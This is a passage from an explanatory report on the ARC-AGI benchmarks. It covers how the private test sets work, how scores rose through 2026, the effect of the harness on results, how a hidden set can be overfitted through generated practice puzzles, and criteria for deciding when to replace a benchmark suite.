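| Who receives them | anyone | companies whose models the foundation tests | a few trusted partners |

To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the tasks to that company's servers. Companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls this set semi-private. In the puzzle competition, entrants see their scores on the semi-private set while they work, so it serves as a feedback suite. The fully private set decides the final ranking and serves as a sealed test.

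### From five years to five months

ARC-AGI-2 appeared on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Blog*. The table shows scores on all three versions. The o3 score comes from the May 2025 paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2, and most of the scores since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | competition winner | about 20% |
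| | 2024 | best competition entry | 53.5% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| | November 2025 | competition winner | 24.0% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% (62.7% on the standard harness) |
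| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% (70.3% on the standard harness) |

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult from 2019 to 2024. Language models grew much larger in those years but made little progress on it until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Less than 15 months after ARC-AGI-2 was released, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on it. Just over five months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score.

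A test that lasted only a short time wasn't necessarily easy to overfit, because AI also improved much faster in 2026 than in 2020. A test has worked if every model passes it because every model has gained the ability it measures.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can also depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. On its lowest reasoning setting above none, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the provider adapter.

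OpenAI had pointed this out in July, after investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly. The harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Feedback from the benchmark influenced this design choice, since OpenAI made the change after studying failed attempts at ARC games. But the settings leave little room for fitting the benchmark, because they contain nothing about the games and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool.

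The adapter score is better for claims about how a model performs with the memory its makers designed for it, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

### Overfitting a private set without seeing it

A private test can lose its value even if no task ever leaks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how:

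1. Ask a model to write new tasks like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, for up to millions of tasks.

If the private tasks resemble the public ones, a model that practises enough puzzles will eventually have practised something close to nearly every private task. Suppose the private puzzles come from 100,000 equally common kinds, and the model can solve any kind it has practised. After $N$ random practice puzzles, the chance that it has missed a given kind is about $e^{-N/100{,}000}$. It will have practised about 10% of the kinds after 10,000 puzzles, about 63% after 100,000, and over 99.99% after a million. Real kinds of puzzle are not equally common, so covering the rare ones would take longer.

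This is a form of generator overfitting in which the generator is a group of human authors who share a format and habits. New puzzles by the same authors wouldn't expose it, because practice prepares the system for those too. This matters because the benchmark is meant to test how a system handles tasks it couldn't prepare for, and a system with enough practice doesn't need to adapt. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants a program that solves ARC puzzles.

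Chollet and colleagues believe that models have already overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores each grid as digits, which are shown to people as colours. The test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model used ARC's colours in its reasoning, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. They can't tell whether the overfitting was accidental or deliberate, or how much it raised scores.

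The colour code is fairly weak evidence of dense practice. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with programs that display them, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web pages. Knowing that 3 means green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The episode shows that Gemini 3 recognised the format, but not how many puzzles it had practised on.

Small specialised systems are better evidence that a fairly high score doesn't require broad ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million weights and trains on ARC puzzles, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, though only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, openly generated large numbers of practice puzzles to train a model with four billion weights. The model also trained on each test puzzle's examples, and it reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2. These systems are far smaller than the leading language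 models, so they don't show how much a large model would gain from the same kind of practice.

### Evidence that the ability is real

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver built on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and other existing models. It generates up to 29 candidate answers by reasoning in text, images and code, then uses a model to compare the reasoning behind them and choose two. Land tuned the solver on public tasks, where it scored 76.1%. It scored 72.9% when the foundation then ran it on the semi-private set.

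If Land had mainly tuned the system to the public puzzles, the semi-private score should have been much lower. But with 120 puzzles in each set, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in favour of the semi-private set to 14 points in favour of the public one. The comparison also tests only for Land's own tuning, because training the underlying models on a million similar puzzles would have raised both scores.

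In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 public puzzles with its extended reasoning turned off, and gave it no ARC-specific training. The model solved 15.5% of the puzzles when asked directly. It solved 67.25% in a harness where some agents look for patterns and another writes a program for the rule, tests it on the puzzle's examples and asks for new ideas if it fails. A model that had memorised the answers would have done better when asked directly, so most of this success came from testing ideas on the puzzle at hand. Moghe and Chin warn that their public scores may overstate what the harness would achieve on the semi-private set.

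The 2026 competition makes leaks an unlikely explanation for high scores on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the fully private puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Chen's system ran offline on puzzles that the foundation had never sent to AI companies. Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%. But competitors can generate practice puzzles, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice that covered the range of possible tasks.

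ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence of wider ability, because its designers intended the private games to be unlike the public ones. GPT-6 Astra still scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with the adapter. On its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote compact notes on each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. Practice on grid puzzles alone would not explain this performance.

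Much smaller systems can now do some of this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline agent built around an open model. The agent records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it plays. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's leaderboard, and none of its weights were trained on the test games.

AI companies had five months to generate practice games similar to the 25 public ones, and outsiders can't check whether they did. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and says its official leaderboard is meant to discount it. But the games' variety makes it harder to cover them thoroughly with practice games, and the agents' notes show them working out rules as they play. Adaptation to new games probably explains much of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. It remains unknown how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-2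 came from practice on similar puzzles.

### Making private tasks unlike public ones

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every task in a private set. ARC-AGI-3 instead has more private games (110) than public ones (25). The public games only demonstrate the format, while the private ones use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap between the two sets.

The designers also tested whether two games differed enough by asking whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each separate solution takes 200 lines and a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both games, the games are probably too similar. The maze team could use the same test on mazes by two designers.

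The public games soon stopped being informative. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) found that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol could complete every public level with about 99% of the possible efficiency score. The model appeared after the games, and Rodionov claims only that the public set is saturated. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. One prize-winning team in the ARC-AGI-3 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard.

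The foundation also uses an early experiment to argue that tuned harnesses don't transfer. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other public games that the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither was among the original three games, so the harness seems to have transferred very well to one unseen game and failed on another. That result is less discouraging than the foundation's conclusion.

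### When a narrowing gap is a bad sign

The foundation tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores. A shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have become familiar, although in most machine learning a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks is a good sign.

Developers can study and train on the public tasks, so scores on them are likely to be inflated. While the semi-private tasks stay hidden, scores there are lower. If those tasks leak, or if developers tune on their results, semi-private scores catch up and the gap closes. An invented example shows how this differs from other causes:

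| What happened | Public | Semi-private | Fully private | New format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 75% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Semi-private tasks leaked | 75% | 72% | 60% | 30% |
| Model practised on a million similar tasks | 92% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Model became more able in general | 92% | 90% | 90% | 65% |

The gap falls from 15 points to 2 or 3 in every case. Scores on the fully private set reveal the leak, but only tasks in a new format distinguish practice from greater ability. The foundation can't easily test a company's model on the fully private set, because sending the tasks to an outside server would make them semi-private. A team that can run its agents on its own machines doesn't have this problem.

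The gap also depends on which set is harder, and the foundation's documents contradict each other on this for ARC-AGI-3. The paper says the public games are easier, while the later testing policy says they are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the official harness (13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard) are consistent with the paper. A team should measure the difficulty of both sets with people or control agents before interpreting a gap.

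The policy accepts a new score from an outside developer's solver only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is strict for sets of 120 puzzles. If both sets were random draws from the same source, a solver with a true pass rate of 75% would exceed the limit about 60% of the time. Land's solver, with a difference of 3.2 points, would also exceed it.

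### When to replace a suite

The foundation now plans a new version roughly every year, and Faisal reports that it aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. A fixed schedule is simple, but the ARC scores suggest more specific conditions, which a team can write down before its first run:

| Sign | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The feedback budget has run out, or tasks may have leaked | replace the tasks and keep the format |
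| Agents do clearly better on the suite than on new tasks of equal difficulty from the same source | replace the tasks and keep the format |
| Agents pass new tasks of the same kind but fail when the same skill takes another form | change the format |
| Narrow systems trained only on this kind of task score well | change the format |
| The best agents differ by only one or two tasks | stop using the suite to compare them |

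Replacing the tasks takes less work than changing the format, but new tasks can't make the test measure transfer again once developers have practice tasks that cover the format. Tasks that are easy to generate and check are therefore a warning sign. If the maze team can produce a million mazes with verified solutions overnight, anyone training an agent to pass its suite can do the same.

ARC-AGI-1 has reached the last condition for the strongest models. Ten models in ARC Prize's table score 98.5% on it. ARC-AGI-2 has nearly reached it, since the 0.8-point gap between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra is one puzzle out of 120. But both suites still separate weaker models. ARC-AGI-1 scores in the same table go as low as 22.7%, so a team working on a small model could learn a lot from it.

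A new format can reveal differences between models that the old one didn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap may mean that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had learned to adapt and Inkling 2 Small had learned to solve grid puzzles, but it could also come from the harness. The table doesn't state which harness each model used, and the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score by as much as 80 points. A team could find out what a change of format reveals by running the same agents on the old and new suites with the same harness.

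Work on a replacement also has to start before the old suite stops measuring transfer. The foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025 and the full version eight months later. In that time it set up a small game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Building the benchmark therefore took longer than the five months that passed before GPT-6 Astra nearly solved it. A small team can't match that effort, but it can commission extra tasks and hold them in reserve. It can also ask each outside designer for tasks in a second format, to use when the first stops measuring transfer.

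Once a new suite is in place, the old one can be added to the training set, as Procgen was for DiscoRL. The team should first run at least one generation of agents on both suites, because any later scores on the old suite will be training scores.
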